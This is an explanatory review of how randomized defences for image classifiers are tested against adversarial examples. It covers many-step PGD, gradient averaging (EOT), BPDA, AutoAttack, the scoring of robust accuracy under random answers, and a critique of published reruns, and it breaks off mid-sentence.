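# Testing randomized defences against adversarial examples: many-step PGD, gradient averaging and AutoAttack

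## Randomized defences and the attacks used to test them

An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning classifier gets it wrong. To a person, the altered image looks the same as the original. One family of defences makes the classifier partly random. The classifier draws new random numbers every time it answers, so it can give different answers for the same image. Researchers hope that a change an attacker works out against one set of random numbers will fail against the next. The only practical way to find out is to attack the defence, most often with a method called projected gradient descent (PGD). Much of the difficulty is in making the attack strong enough that its failure is evidence that the defence works.

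### The attacker and the score

Most work on images measures how slight a change is by its largest effect on any single pixel value (the ℓ∞ norm) and caps that at a limit, written ε. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual limit is 8/255, which Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) also chose for the public leaderboard of defences in *RobustBench*. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may raise or lower every red, green and blue value by up to 8. Older papers often write the nearly identical 0.031. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) acknowledge in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that real attackers have no reason to respect such a limit, but defend it, arguing that a model that fails under this narrow rule will almost certainly fail under realistic ones too.

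The usual experiment assumes a white-box attacker, who has full knowledge of the model's architecture, its trained weights and the workings of the defence. This follows Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which holds that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows its design. For randomized defences, the attacker in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) knows the distribution that the random numbers come from, but not the numbers that will be drawn for each query. Carlini and colleagues consider it fair to keep these numbers secret, because the defender can easily replace them and nobody can extract them by querying the model. A random vector that the defender picks once and adds to every output would not be a fair secret, because the attacker could find it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

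The experiment measures robust accuracy, the percentage of test images that the model still classifies correctly after the attack. Ideally, it would count only the images that the model classifies correctly under every allowed change, but nobody can compute that for a network of useful size. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, each with up to 17 settings inside the 8/255 limit, which makes roughly 10^3780 candidate images. Researchers therefore use the result of an attack instead.

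Accuracy measured under any one attack is an upper bound on accuracy against the best possible attack. Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 test images correctly, and an attack then causes errors on 400 of those. Robust accuracy under that attack is 50%. Anyone can confirm the 400 failures by running the model on the altered images, but the other 500 images might still fail under a different attack. If a second attack broke another 100, the figure would drop to 40%. A weak attack therefore makes a defence look more robust than it is. (With a random model, the measurement also has sampling error, and "still correct" needs a definition.) A defender would have to show that no attack works, since a single working attack is enough to refute the defence.

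Evaluators therefore put weight on adaptive attacks. An attacker designs an adaptive attack after the defence is complete, using full knowledge of it, subject only to the agreed rules about knowledge and perturbation size. Carlini and colleagues don't count running existing attacks on their default settings, because those attacks were tuned on earlier defences. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) go further and argue that nobody can automate the design of adaptive attacks. It also makes no sense to limit the attacker's computing time to, say, a few thousand steps, because, as Athalye and colleagues point out, a defence that takes ten seconds to break instead of one is no more robust.

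### PGD and its averaged form

PGD treats the attack as an optimization problem. The attacker picks a loss function L, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse, and keeps adjusting the image to increase it. The gradient of the loss gives, for each pixel value, the direction in which to push. In the version that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used, one step is

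$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x_t), y))\big)$$

where $x_t$ is the image after t steps, y the true label, f the model and α the step size. (The name says "descent" because going up the loss is the same as going down its negative.) The sign function throws away the size of each gradient entry and keeps only its plus or minus, so every pixel value with a nonzero gradient moves by exactly α. When the rule limits the largest change to any pixel value, that is the steepest way up. The projection Π then clips whatever has strayed outside the allowed set. With α = 2/255 and ε = 8/255, a colour value that starts at 100 and gets a plus every time goes to 102, 104, 106 and 108, and stays there. PGD-k means PGD with k steps.

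The formula leaves several settings for the attacker to choose. The number of steps and the step size should be chosen together, since many tiny steps may move the input no farther than a few large ones. Attackers commonly start at a random point inside the allowed set, and may restart from several such points and keep whichever run succeeds. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong answer, while a targeted one aims for a particular wrong class. The targeted attack is harder, so its success can be more meaningful on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection in which some classes are so similar that confusing them hardly counts as an error (a German shepherd labelled as a Doberman, for instance).

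The result of an attack also depends on its loss, which is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the true class. The gradient of cross-entropy shrinks towards zero as that probability approaches 1, and on a very confident model the computer may round it to exactly zero. The attacker then has no direction to follow, although a slightly different picture might fool the model easily. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) notes in its review of current practice that scores still depend heavily on such details.

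Mądry and colleagues found that PGD ended at similar loss values across many random restarts, and they conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. However, their formula is for a model with one gradient at each image, and a randomized model has a different gradient for each draw of its random numbers, θ. The attacker therefore has to choose which θ to use when computing the gradient of the resulting model, $f_\theta$.

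The usual answer is expectation over transformation (EOT), which began life in a different setting. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, wanted physical objects that would fool a classifier from many camera angles and under changing light, and they printed a turtle that a classifier took for a rifle. Their method was to sample a batch of viewpoints at every step and optimize the average over them. An attacker can do the same with randomness inside a defence:

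$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\Big(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \nabla_x L(f_{\theta_j}(x_t), y)\Big)\Big)$$

The attacker draws m independent sets of random numbers, computes a gradient for each, and averages the gradients before taking the sign. Some gradient entries are close to zero and change sign from one draw to the next, and the sign function turns these small fluctuations into full steps of size α. Averaging first means the fluctuations can cancel.

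EOT-m means averaging the gradient over m random draws, so EOT-1 is plain PGD. With averaging, a run of k steps needs k × m gradient computations per image. *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) calls this product the gradient budget and uses it to compare attacks fairly. For example, PGD-50 without averaging has the same budget as PGD-10 with EOT-5.

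Athalye and colleagues introduced the backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) in 2018 to attack defences that contain an operation with no usable gradient, such as JPEG compression. The attacker runs the real defence on the forward pass, but replaces the operation with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. This approximation is often the identity function, which returns its input unchanged.

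Gradient masking occurs when a defended model has adversarial examples but its gradients do not help an attacker find them. PGD then fails because it follows those gradients, so the measured robust accuracy is high even though the model may be no harder to fool than an undefended one.

### Where the randomness enters

The notation $f_\theta$ covers every randomized defence, but defences differ in where θ enters, which affects how much compute a gradient takes and how much the gradient varies between draws of θ.

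The oldest randomized defences transform the input. In 2018, Xie and colleagues proposed a defence that enlarges a 299 × 299 pixel image to a random size below 331 × 331, then pads it with zeros at a random position to reach 331 × 331. This allows about 12,500 combinations of size and position. They thought it was computationally impossible to attack over many more combinations than they had tried, but an attacker who samples combinations does not need to try them all. In the same year, Guo and colleagues cropped and rescaled images. BaRT, a later defence, applies a random mix of transformations from a set of 25, each with its own random settings.

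Other defences simply add noise. Randomized smoothing adds Gaussian noise to the image and typically takes a vote over the classifications of many noisy copies. Its inventors wanted a mathematical guarantee for the voted answer, but people also test it as an ordinary defence. The noise can be large. One setting that Gao and colleagues tested has a standard deviation of 0.5 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, about sixteen times the 8/255 limit.

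The randomness can also be inside the network. Stochastic activation pruning sets a random selection of each layer's activations to zero, with probabilities that depend on their size, and scales up the rest. Bayesian neural networks sample new weights for each prediction. In *Torchattacks*, a software library of attacks, Kim (2020) mentions one such network, Adv-BNN, as a case for averaged PGD.

A defender might instead train five complete networks and pick one at random for each query. θ is then a number from one to five. A white-box attacker can compute all five gradients and average them with no sampling error.

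Diffusion purification is the most elaborate of these designs. DiffPure, the best-known example, adds noise to the image to mask the attacker's small change, then removes the noise with a diffusion model, a generative network that has learned to turn noise into pictures. The cleaned image then goes to an ordinary classifier. Computing an exact gradient requires backpropagating through every cleaning step, and Gao and colleagues named complexity and the amount of computation as the obstacles to understanding how robust DiffPure is.

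Randomizing the input lowers accuracy on ordinary images, because a classifier trained only on clean images does badly on noisy or distorted ones. Defenders usually compensate by training the classifier on images randomized in the same way. Gao and colleagues argue that this training undoes the protection, because a classifier that gives the same answer whatever the random numbers are behaves as though the defence were absent.

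### AutoAttack, and the dispute over averaging

PGD leaves so many settings open that two teams can run it on the same model and get quite different scores. To remove that freedom, Croce and Hein (2020) proposed AutoAttack in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. AutoAttack runs four attacks with the same settings for every model, and an image counts as broken if any of them breaks it. Two of the attacks are variants of Auto-PGD (APGD), which sets its own step size. AutoAttack has a "standard" version for deterministic models and a "rand" version for randomized ones. Croce and Hein offered it as a minimum test for any new defence and did not claim it was the ultimate attack. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) calls it a popular benchmark and credits its fixed settings, automatic convergence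 checks and variety of attacks. Kim uses the abbreviation APGD for averaged PGD, not Auto-PGD.

This doesn't settle whether an attacker needs to average gradients over random draws. The case for averaging dates to a 2018 paper by Athalye and colleagues, which listed randomness among the causes of masked gradients. A gradient from one draw leads towards an image that fools the model on that draw, but the attacker needs an image that fools it on future draws. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues described this averaging, known as expectation over transformation (EOT), as a standard technique for models with random components.

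Gao and colleagues retested defences that others had broken with gradient averaging, this time without the averaging. They concluded that it had been mostly unnecessary, provided the attack took enough small steps. Each step of plain PGD uses a new random draw from the defence, so a long run already does some averaging.

The two positions are closer than they seem. The 2018 paper states without qualification that a single draw is ineffective, but it does so when criticizing an evaluation that took only one step, so the statement has little bearing on an attack that takes 500 steps with a new draw at each. Gao and colleagues limit their claim to defences with modest randomness and accept that averaging helps once the randomness is large. The remaining disagreement is therefore mostly empirical and depends on how much a particular defence's gradient varies between draws and how much of that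 variation a given budget can average out.

Many papers report an AutoAttack result, sometimes alongside an averaged attack. *DRIFT* (2025), which proposes a defence based on filtering the input, reports results for the standard version of AutoAttack and for 40-step PGD with BPDA and five draws per step. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), whose targets include DiffPure, also uses five draws by default. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) tests its own randomized model more thoroughly, using the rand version of AutoAttack, averaged PGD at several strengths, and attacks that need no gradient from the defended model. It also warns that attacks which mishandle randomness make a defence look better than it is. Croce and colleagues built the RobustBench leaderboard on AutoAttack but excluded randomized classifiers, because averaging might not be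 enough and they knew of no standard test that worked reliably across such models.

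## What robust accuracy means when the model's answer varies

A deterministic model gives the same answer every time it sees an altered image, but a randomized model may get the image wrong on one run and right on the next, so "the attack succeeded" can mean several things. In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) evaluated DiffPure ten times on each attacked image, and for 46.3% of the images the ten answers were a mixture of right and wrong.

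Take one fixed altered image x′ with true label y, and let q be the probability that the model misclassifies it:

$$q = \Pr_\theta\big[f_\theta(x') \neq y\big]$$

The probability is over the model's random draws θ. A deterministic model's q can only be 0 or 1, while a randomized model's q can be anywhere from 0 to 1. The harm from a given q depends on how the system uses the model.

### Three scores from one probability

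If the model answers once, it is right with probability 1 − q. This is single-draw accuracy.

Vote accuracy applies when the system runs the model n times and returns the most common answer. If all the wrong answers name the same class, and ignoring ties, the vote is right with probability

$$\Pr\big[\mathrm{Binomial}(n, q) < n/2\big]$$

Repeated-try accuracy applies when the attacker can submit the same image $r$ times and needs only one error. If each try uses an independent random draw and has error probability $q$, the model is right every time with probability $(1-q)^r$.

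| q | Single draw | Vote over 500 draws | Ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | almost 100% | 60% |
| 0.3 | 70% | almost 100% | 3% |
| 0.6 | 40% | almost 0% | 0.01% |

At q = 0.3, the model is right 70% of the time on a single draw, but the probability that it errs at least once in ten draws is 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97%. A 500-draw vote on the same image is almost never wrong, because it would contain about 150 errors, give or take 10, and it fails only if there are at least 250. At q = 0.6, the expected number of errors is 300, and the vote is right only a few times in a million.

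The last figure depends on the wrong answers agreeing. If the 60% of wrong answers split evenly between "dog" and "deer", the true class still leads with 40% against 30% each, and usually wins the vote. An attacker facing a vote therefore does better to push towards one wrong class. An attacker who can retry can use any wrong class, and can succeed even if q is only a few percent.

The average over a test set isn't enough to calculate one score from another. Suppose single-draw accuracy is 70%. If every image has q = 0.3, accuracy over ten tries is 3%. If instead 70% of the images never fail and 30% always do, accuracy over ten tries is still 70%, and so is vote accuracy. Real defences lie between these extremes. Wang and colleagues ran DiffPure on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and found an average accuracy of 90.98% per draw, but only 76.56% of images were classified correctly in all ten draws.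 If the errors had been spread evenly over the images, the second figure would have been about 39%. The 14-point drop came from resubmitting the same images, without any attack.

The scores differ under attack as well. For one attack on DiffPure, *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) reports 39.45% accuracy when a vote over ten draws decides the answer, and 17.19% when a single wrong draw among the ten counts as a failure. A paper that reports "robust accuracy" for a randomized model without saying which score it means leaves out a choice that can change the figure more than many choices of attack would.

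### Which deployment each score fits

Single-draw accuracy fits a system that answers once and gives the attacker one submission. *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (Sharad, Truong and colleagues, 2018) defines an attack as a game with this limit. The attacker may know everything about the classifier's design and may experiment freely, but can submit only one altered version of each original image for scoring, and the model classifies it with fresh random numbers. The paper sets this limit so that trivial variations on one success don't count as further successes.

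Real systems often have no such rule. Wang and colleagues give the example of a laboratory with a face-recognition lock that allows five attempts, so r = 5 is natural. Kassis and colleagues point to spam and phishing filters, which may keep no record of earlier attempts and so leave r unlimited. In that case almost any randomness in the answer is dangerous. An image with q = 0.01 looks safe on one draw, but an attacker who submits it 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A repeated-try score therefore means little unless the evaluator also states r.

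Vote accuracy suits a system whose owner is willing to run the model n times on every query. That is normal for randomized smoothing, whose original version used 100 noisy copies, and Sharad and colleagues test another defence that votes over 10,000. It is much less practical for DiffPure, which has to run a diffusion model for every vote. Wang and colleagues add that voting makes a random defence behave more like a deterministic one, so the defender may lose whatever benefit the randomness gave. An attacker can also resubmit an image to a voting system, and the repeated-try formula still holds if q is replaced by the probability that the whole vote is wrong.

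### The attacker chooses before the draw

All of these formulas assume an order of moves. The attacker, who knows the distribution of θ but not the coming draw, has to commit to x′ before the model makes the draw that counts. The best possible attacker under this rule achieves

$$\max_{x'} \Pr_\theta\big[f_\theta(x') \neq y\big]$$

An attacker who could see θ first would choose a different image for each draw, and would do at least as well. Suppose a defence picks one of two networks with equal probability, and the attacker can fool either one on a certain photograph, but no allowed change fools both. The attacker would succeed half the time if they had to choose the image before the draw, and every time if they knew which network had been picked.

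Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, study the reverse order, giving the attacker the exact random values that the model will use. They consider this realistic if the attacker has learned the seed of the random number generator. Sharad and colleagues require the defender to seed the generator from an unpredictable key to prevent this. Yuezhang and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, use the same comparison to split a defence's measured robustness into two parts. They call the part that remains when the random values are fixed "genuine" and attribute the rest to gradient masking.

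The two-network example suggests that this is too harsh on randomness. Robustness there is zero with the random choice fixed and 50% as measured, but poor gradients don't cause the gap, because no attack could succeed more than 50% of the time on a single draw. The amount Yuezhang and Wei subtract can therefore include real protection against an attacker who gets one try, as well as search failures that a better attack would avoid. That protection is weak, since ten tries would beat the two networks with probability 99.9%.

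### Searching and scoring on separate draws

Restarting PGD and keeping whichever run succeeds is harmless with a deterministic model, because the model will misclassify the same input again. With a randomized model, it can produce a large error in the measured robust accuracy.

Suppose an evaluator restarts PGD ten times on one image, and each restart produces an altered image that the model misclassifies with probability q = 0.3. The evaluator runs the model once on each of the ten results and counts the image as broken if any of them fools the model, which happens 97% of the time. But if the evaluator ran the model again on an altered image that had fooled it, the model would misclassify that image only 30% of the time. Over a test set of such images, the evaluator would report a robust accuracy of about 3%, although single-draw accuracy is 70%.

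Selecting a candidate on which the model failed often by chance makes the defence look weaker than it is, whereas a weak attack makes it look stronger. The measured accuracy is then no longer an upper bound on accuracy against the best attack. Running the model more often on each candidate reduces the error but doesn't remove it. With 100 runs on each of the ten candidates, the highest observed failure rate would still average about 37%, although every candidate's true rate is 30%. The remedy is to craft and choose the altered image using one set of draws, then estimate q on new draws without changing the image.

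It is easy to fall short of this without noticing. Wang and colleagues test the current image at each step on draws they have not yet used to alter it, and they argue that this prevents information from leaking. This is true of any single step, but their algorithm returns the lowest robustness over all steps, so the same draws both pick the step and score it. Kassis and colleagues likewise check for success at every step and stop when they find it. With ten draws at each of 100 steps, an image gets up to 1,000 chances to fail. Even if the attack achieved nothing and q stayed at 0.002 throughout, the model would err at least once with probability 86%, compared with 2% for ten draws. An attacker who sent every intermediate image to the live system would have those 1,000 chances, but then the score should be reported as robustness over 1,000 tries, not ten. How far this lowered the published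 figures depends on how many images had a small but nonzero q. AutoAttack's rule for choosing which altered image to keep raises the same question.

Scoring on too few draws causes the opposite error in repeated-try accuracy. If q = 0.3 and the evaluator makes one draw, then treats the result as though it held for ten tries, the estimate averages 70% when the truth is 3%. Wang and colleagues prove that putting the observed failure rate into $(1-q)^r$ gives too high an answer on average whenever the number of draws N is no larger than r. With at least r draws, an unbiased estimate exists. If the model erred e times in N draws, it is

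$$\binom{N-r}{e} \Big/ \binom{N}{e}$$

This is the fraction of all selections of r draws from the N that contain no error. With two errors in 20 draws, it gives 24% for ten tries, whereas the simple formula with a 10% failure rate gives 35%.

### How precise the score is

Even with separate draws, the score has ordinary statistical error from two sources, the model's random numbers and the evaluator's choice of test images. Let $p_i$ be the single-draw accuracy on altered image i. If the evaluator takes N random images and runs the model R times on each, the standard error of the average is

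$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\left(\mathrm{Var}(p_i) + \frac{\mathrm{E}[p_i(1-p_i)]}{R}\right)}$$

Repeat runs shrink only the second term, while more images shrink both. For 512 images, one run and an accuracy near 47%, the standard error is about 2.2 percentage points, so a 95% interval is roughly 43% to 51%. If half the images have $p_i$ = 0.9 and the other half 0.04, unlimited reruns on the same 512 images would reduce the standard error only from 2.2 points to 1.9.

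Li and colleagues (2024), in *ADBM*, ran their attack on DiffPure three times on 512 random CIFAR-10 images and reported 45.83% robust accuracy. They could not have learned from agreement between the runs whether those images were easier than average. Yuezhang and Wei quote 46.84% from Lee and Kim's *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023), but a one-point difference is too small to interpret on samples of this size. Sharad and colleagues averaged over 200 runs, which nearly eliminates the model's own noise, but they used 100 altered images for each attack, which leaves a standard error of up to 5 points.

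Comparing two attacks on the same images helps because an easy image is then easy for both, and because the evaluator can look at the images on which the results differ. Kassis and colleagues dismiss a difference of 1.17 percentage points between two attacks because it amounts to three images out of 256.

They also call it statistically invalid to judge each image by a single random evaluation. This objection is too strong for average single-draw accuracy over a test set, because good and bad luck on individual images largely cancel. It holds when the goal is to estimate q for a particular image or predict the outcome of several tries.

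### Persistent attackers and deterministic versions

If attackers benefit from retrying, a defender might do better to remove the randomness. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) recommends this wherever possible. Its argument about deployment is much stronger than its argument about how well random defences resist PGD.

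The deployment argument concerns an attacker who sends the same image repeatedly, sees only the predicted label, and needs one misclassification. Lucas and colleagues call the advantage gained by repetition the "Nag Factor", a term from research on children who keep asking until their parents give in. To make a defence deterministic, they reset its random seed to the same value before every prediction. Suppose the random version classifies an image correctly with probability p. The deterministic version, with a seed chosen once at random, is also correct with probability p, but it gives the same answer on every try. After N tries, its expected accuracy is still p, while the random version's is $p^N$.

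They measured the effect on randomized smoothing. For every CIFAR-10 test image, they classified 100,000 noisy copies, divided the results into groups of n, and took the most common class in each group as one prediction. From these predictions they calculated each image's probability of error, and then the accuracy after any number of tries. The random version did worse than the deterministic one at every n they tried, including the 100 copies that the original defence used. A vote over 100 copies almost always gives the same answer for an image with q = 0.3, but the answer can still vary when q is close to a half.

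Lucas and colleagues describe no adversarial change to the images in this experiment, only the defence's own noise, so it isolates the disadvantage of random answers. The deterministic version's advantage also depends on the attacker resubmitting an identical image. An attacker who makes a slightly different change each time gets new chances against a deterministic model too.

They also argue that removing the randomness reduces robustness only slightly, even against a white-box attacker. They ran PGD against random and deterministic versions of three defences on CIFAR-10, using each defence's published code and the same kind of PGD its inventors used.

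For randomized smoothing, the two versions reached the same robust accuracy once the vote included about five noisy copies. Lucas and colleagues conclude that the protection comes from combining several predictions around the original image, and that it makes no difference whether the attacker can predict the noise.

The energy-based defence uses a network that both classifies images and scores how plausible they are. It adds noise to an image, then repeatedly adjusts the image to raise its plausibility score. Lucas and colleagues attacked it with a version of PGD that searches for the smallest change that works. They compared the random and deterministic versions at four perturbation sizes, with one, two or five copies of the image per prediction, and the results were nearly identical throughout.

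The result was different for DiffPure. Against the APGD attack from AutoAttack, the random original had 88% robust accuracy and a version with one fixed seed had 67%. Cycling through two fixed seeds gave 83%, and cycling through three matched the original. The version with one fixed seed kept 76% of the original's robust accuracy, and Lucas and colleagues take this as evidence that most of DiffPure's robustness comes from the denoising.

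There are good reasons to doubt that reading. The fall from 88% to 67% nearly triples the error rate, which is hard to describe as similar robustness. More importantly, 88% is close to DiffPure's accuracy with no attack at all (89% to 91% according to other researchers), so the attack evidently did very little to the random version. Later attacks reduced its accuracy much further. Lucas and colleagues do not state the number of steps, the number of averaged gradients or the perturbation limit for this run, so readers cannot judge how strong the attack was meant to be. Both 67% and 88% are loose upper bounds on robust accuracy, and their ratio is weak evidence of where the robustness comes from.

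Liu and colleagues later reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that diffusion purification loses most of its robustness when the attacker knows every random value. Yuezhang and Wei give the remaining accuracy as 16.8%. A stronger attack may explain much of the difference from 67%, but the two experiments may also have fixed different sources of randomness. Lucas and colleagues fixed the seed for the noise added at the start, which they describe as DiffPure's only random component, but the denoising process can also add fresh noise as it runs. When Liu and colleagues revealed only the starting noise to the attacker, a version with random denoising kept a significant part of its robustness, while a version with deterministic denoising lost almost all of it. If the denoising noise in the 2023 experiment was still random, its "deterministic" DiffPure was only partly deterministic.

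The argument about persistent attackers still holds, because it depends on probability, not on how good PGD is. Lucas and colleagues also ask authors who use randomness to test a deterministic version of their defence, which evaluators can check for failures with simpler tools. But fixing the seed has drawbacks. Randomized smoothing loses its mathematical guarantee, which relies on fresh noise, and Lucas and colleagues accept that randomness hinders attackers who can only query the model, without access to its gradients.

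## What PGD with many steps achieves without averaging

To argue against routine gradient averaging, Gao and colleagues first tested a simple defence that rotates each image by a random angle between −90 and 90 degrees before classifying it. They ran two attacks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, each using 50 gradients per image and the usual perturbation limit of 8/255. One took 50 steps without averaging, and the other took ten steps, averaging the gradients from five random rotations at each. Both attacks succeeded on every photograph when any wrong class counted, and on 99.0% when the classifier had to output a particular wrong class. The example command in the published code, *stochastic preprocessing defenses*, has the model vote over 20 rotations, so lucky single rotations probably don't explain the successes.

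Both attacks succeed on nearly every image, so the test cannot rank them. It does show that an attack designed for deterministic models can succeed despite randomness on this scale.

### Five attacks rerun with one draw per step

Gao and colleagues then took five attacks from the 2018 paper by Athalye and colleagues and the 2020 paper by Tramèr and colleagues. They ran the original code with one draw per step and otherwise changed only the number of steps and the step size.

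Guo and colleagues' random cropping defence cuts 30 patches of 90 × 90 pixels from a 299 × 299 image, classifies each patch and takes a vote. The 2018 attack averaged its gradient over 30 patches at each step and reduced accuracy to zero. With one patch per step, each gradient covers only 9% of the image. Gao and colleagues kept the 1,000 steps but reduced the step size from 0.1 to 0.001.

Xie and colleagues' random rescaling defence resizes and pads the image. Their own strongest attack used a small, fixed set of sizes and positions and left the classifier with 32.8% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues concluded that this attack had overfitted to its fixed set. When they drew new sizes and positions at every step, accuracy fell to zero, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the model misclassified the image ten times out of ten. Gao and colleagues got the same result with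 one new draw per step. Against this defence, using new draws evidently matters far more than how many are used in each step.

*Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense* (2018) proposes activation pruning, which zeroes random activations, to protect already trained networks. The 2018 attack used 500 steps with ten draws at each, whereas the paper's own test used one step.

The discontinuous activation defence keeps only the largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero, so tiny changes to the image switch outputs on and off and make the model's scores jump. Although the defence contains no randomness, Gao and colleagues included it because Tramèr and colleagues had broken it by averaging gradients over as many as 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image.

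Statistical detection compares the classifier's scores for an image with its scores for noisy copies, and rejects the image if the scores shift too much. An attacker must fool the classifier and pass this check. Tramèr and colleagues did so by picking an ordinary image from another class and changing the attacked image until its scores matched that image's, both with and without noise.

| Defence | Gradients with averaging (steps × draws) | Success | Gradients without averaging | Success |
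|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random cropping | 1,000 × 30 = 30,000 | 100% | 1,000 | 99.0% |
| Random rescaling | 1,000 × 30 = 30,000 | 100% | 200 | 100% |
| Activation pruning | 500 × 10 = 5,000 | 100% | 500 | 100% |
| Discontinuous activation | 100 × 1,000 = 100,000 | 100% | 40,000 | 98.4% |
| Statistical detection | 100 × 40 = 4,000 | 100% | 4,000 | 96.1% |

Running plain PGD for enough steps, with a suitable step size, would have shown that these defences didn't work. But some of the five rows are better evidence about randomness than others.

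The activation pruning result is the most doubtful. *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (2020) reports that the 2018 attackers had rebuilt the defence incorrectly, which weakened it. Their averaged attack was not effective against the correct version, and it took a new use of BPDA to reduce accuracy to 0.1%. Gao and colleagues say they used the 2018 code and settings, so they probably attacked the weakened version. If so, their 100% is little evidence about the real defence, which had an obstacle that neither averaging nor plain steps had overcome.

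In the discontinuous activation result, the attacker adds the noise. The network always gives the same gradient for the same image, so there is nothing to average until the attacker perturbs the image at random. Gao and colleagues describe their attack as adding Gaussian noise, with one noisy copy per step. Tramèr and colleagues had earlier tried ordinary PGD with 400 steps and no added noise, and it seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. So, strictly speaking, the defence did resist plain PGD, at least at 400 steps.

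The gradient count listed for that row is also too low. The original code started with 100 copies, then used 1,000 from step 20 and 20,000 from step 40, but Gao and colleagues entered 1,000 in their table. If the attack ran for all 100 steps, it used about 1.2 million gradients. That makes the 40,000-gradient attack look more efficient, but Tramèr and colleagues were trying to break the defence and had no reason to limit the number of gradients. The same applies to the 30,000 gradients in the first two rows. Nobody had looked for the smallest averaged attack that would work, so the table can't show that plain PGD is 30 or 150 times more efficient.

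Statistical detection is the only row with equal budgets, and there averaging did better by 3.9 percentage points. Gao and colleagues note that they did not tune the step size further, so the gap might close. Either way, most of the attack's success came from the choice of objective. Before Tramèr and colleagues accounted for the noise, matching the scores of another image got past the detector 83% of the time, or 90% against a version with ten sources of noise. The defence's inventors had combined averaging with the usual PGD objective and had little success. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that averaging is not enough if the attacker optimizes the wrong objective, and the same must hold for extra steps.

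The papers disagree about some of the experimental settings. Gao and colleagues say the detection test used ImageNet, but Tramèr and colleagues used CIFAR-10. Gao and colleagues also call the reruns untargeted, although Athalye and colleagues used targeted attacks, which are harder, on ImageNet. If the one-draw attacks on cropping and rescaling could succeed with any wrong answer rather than a chosen one, the comparison favours those attacks.

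### Why small steps can replace averaging

How well a long run of plain PGD averages over its draws depends on the step size.

Suppose the gradient for one colour value is positive on 60% of draws and negative on 40%, and the attacker's best choice is the top of the value's allowed range. On a scale from 0 to 1, a step of 0.1 is wider than the whole range that the 8/255 limit allows, so the latest draw alone determines whether the value lands on the top or bottom edge, and it lands on the wrong one 40% of the time. With steps of 0.1/255, the size that Gao and colleagues used against the discontinuous activation, the value rises by a net one step for every five taken. After reaching the top, it stays on average about two steps below the edge, so wrong draws do almost no damage.

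Their results for the discontinuous activation fit this account. When they plotted accuracy against the number of gradients used, the one-draw attack with small steps and the averaged attack with larger steps followed almost the same curve.

The rescaling result does not fit this explanation. According to the appendix, the one-draw run kept the original step size of 0.1, so the final image depended on the sign of only one gradient at each pixel, with no small moves to accumulate. The attack still succeeded on every image. The most likely reason is that enlarging a photograph by up to 10% and moving it slightly hardly changes which perturbations fool the classifier, so the attacker had very little randomness to average out.

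### What carries over to a new defence

Gao and colleagues knew that all five defences could be broken. When a one-draw attack failed, they could keep adjusting the step size until it succeeded, as they may have done with random cropping. Someone testing a new defence doesn't know whether an attack exists. If plain PGD fails with a step of 0.1, they may conclude that the defence is robust, even if a step of 0.001 would have broken it.

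The averaged attack also left the five defences with almost no robustness. This makes them a poor test of whether plain PGD matches an averaged attack in general, because even an inefficient attack can break a defence that has so little robustness. If a defence keeps, say, 40% accuracy under the best available attack, a weaker attack might leave it with 50%, and the evaluator would overestimate its robustness.

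*Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) offers modest evidence in favour of plain PGD, though it comes from people testing their own defence, which they believed had survived. The paper reports that averaging gradients over several draws made the attack no stronger than standard PGD, and that accuracy was stable under 1,000 steps and ten random restarts. It takes this as a sign that the ordinary gradients were reliable. Two gradient attacks could also agree because both failed in the same way, but that is less likely here because Square, which uses no gradients, was weaker than either.

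Tramèr and colleagues attacked a generative classifier, which scores how well each class explains the image, using random samples to compute the scores. Increasing the number of PGD steps or the number of samples didn't help, but trying thousands of random perturbations worked much better. The scores varied so much between runs that the model misclassified even unaltered images 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could keep submitting the same image until the model misclassified it.

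*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) reports that even PGD on the exact average loss overestimates the robustness of a defence that picks one of several networks at random. Agreement between plain and averaged PGD therefore doesn't prove that both have found the best attack.

Gao and colleagues write that their reruns do not invalidate averaging for stronger evaluations. They advise starting with standard attacks, tuning them properly, and turning to averaging only after that. If plain PGD breaks a defence, the evaluator also learns that the defence was weak against ordinary attackers, which they would not have learned by succeeding first with a more elaborate attack. This is good advice about the order of work, but it does not mean that an evaluator can safely stop when a plain attack fails.

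### Why few defences are random enough

A useful classifier has to give the right answer for most values of its random numbers. Gao and colleagues argue that this requirement limits how much protection randomness can give. They call a classifier F invariant to a random transformation $t_\theta$ if

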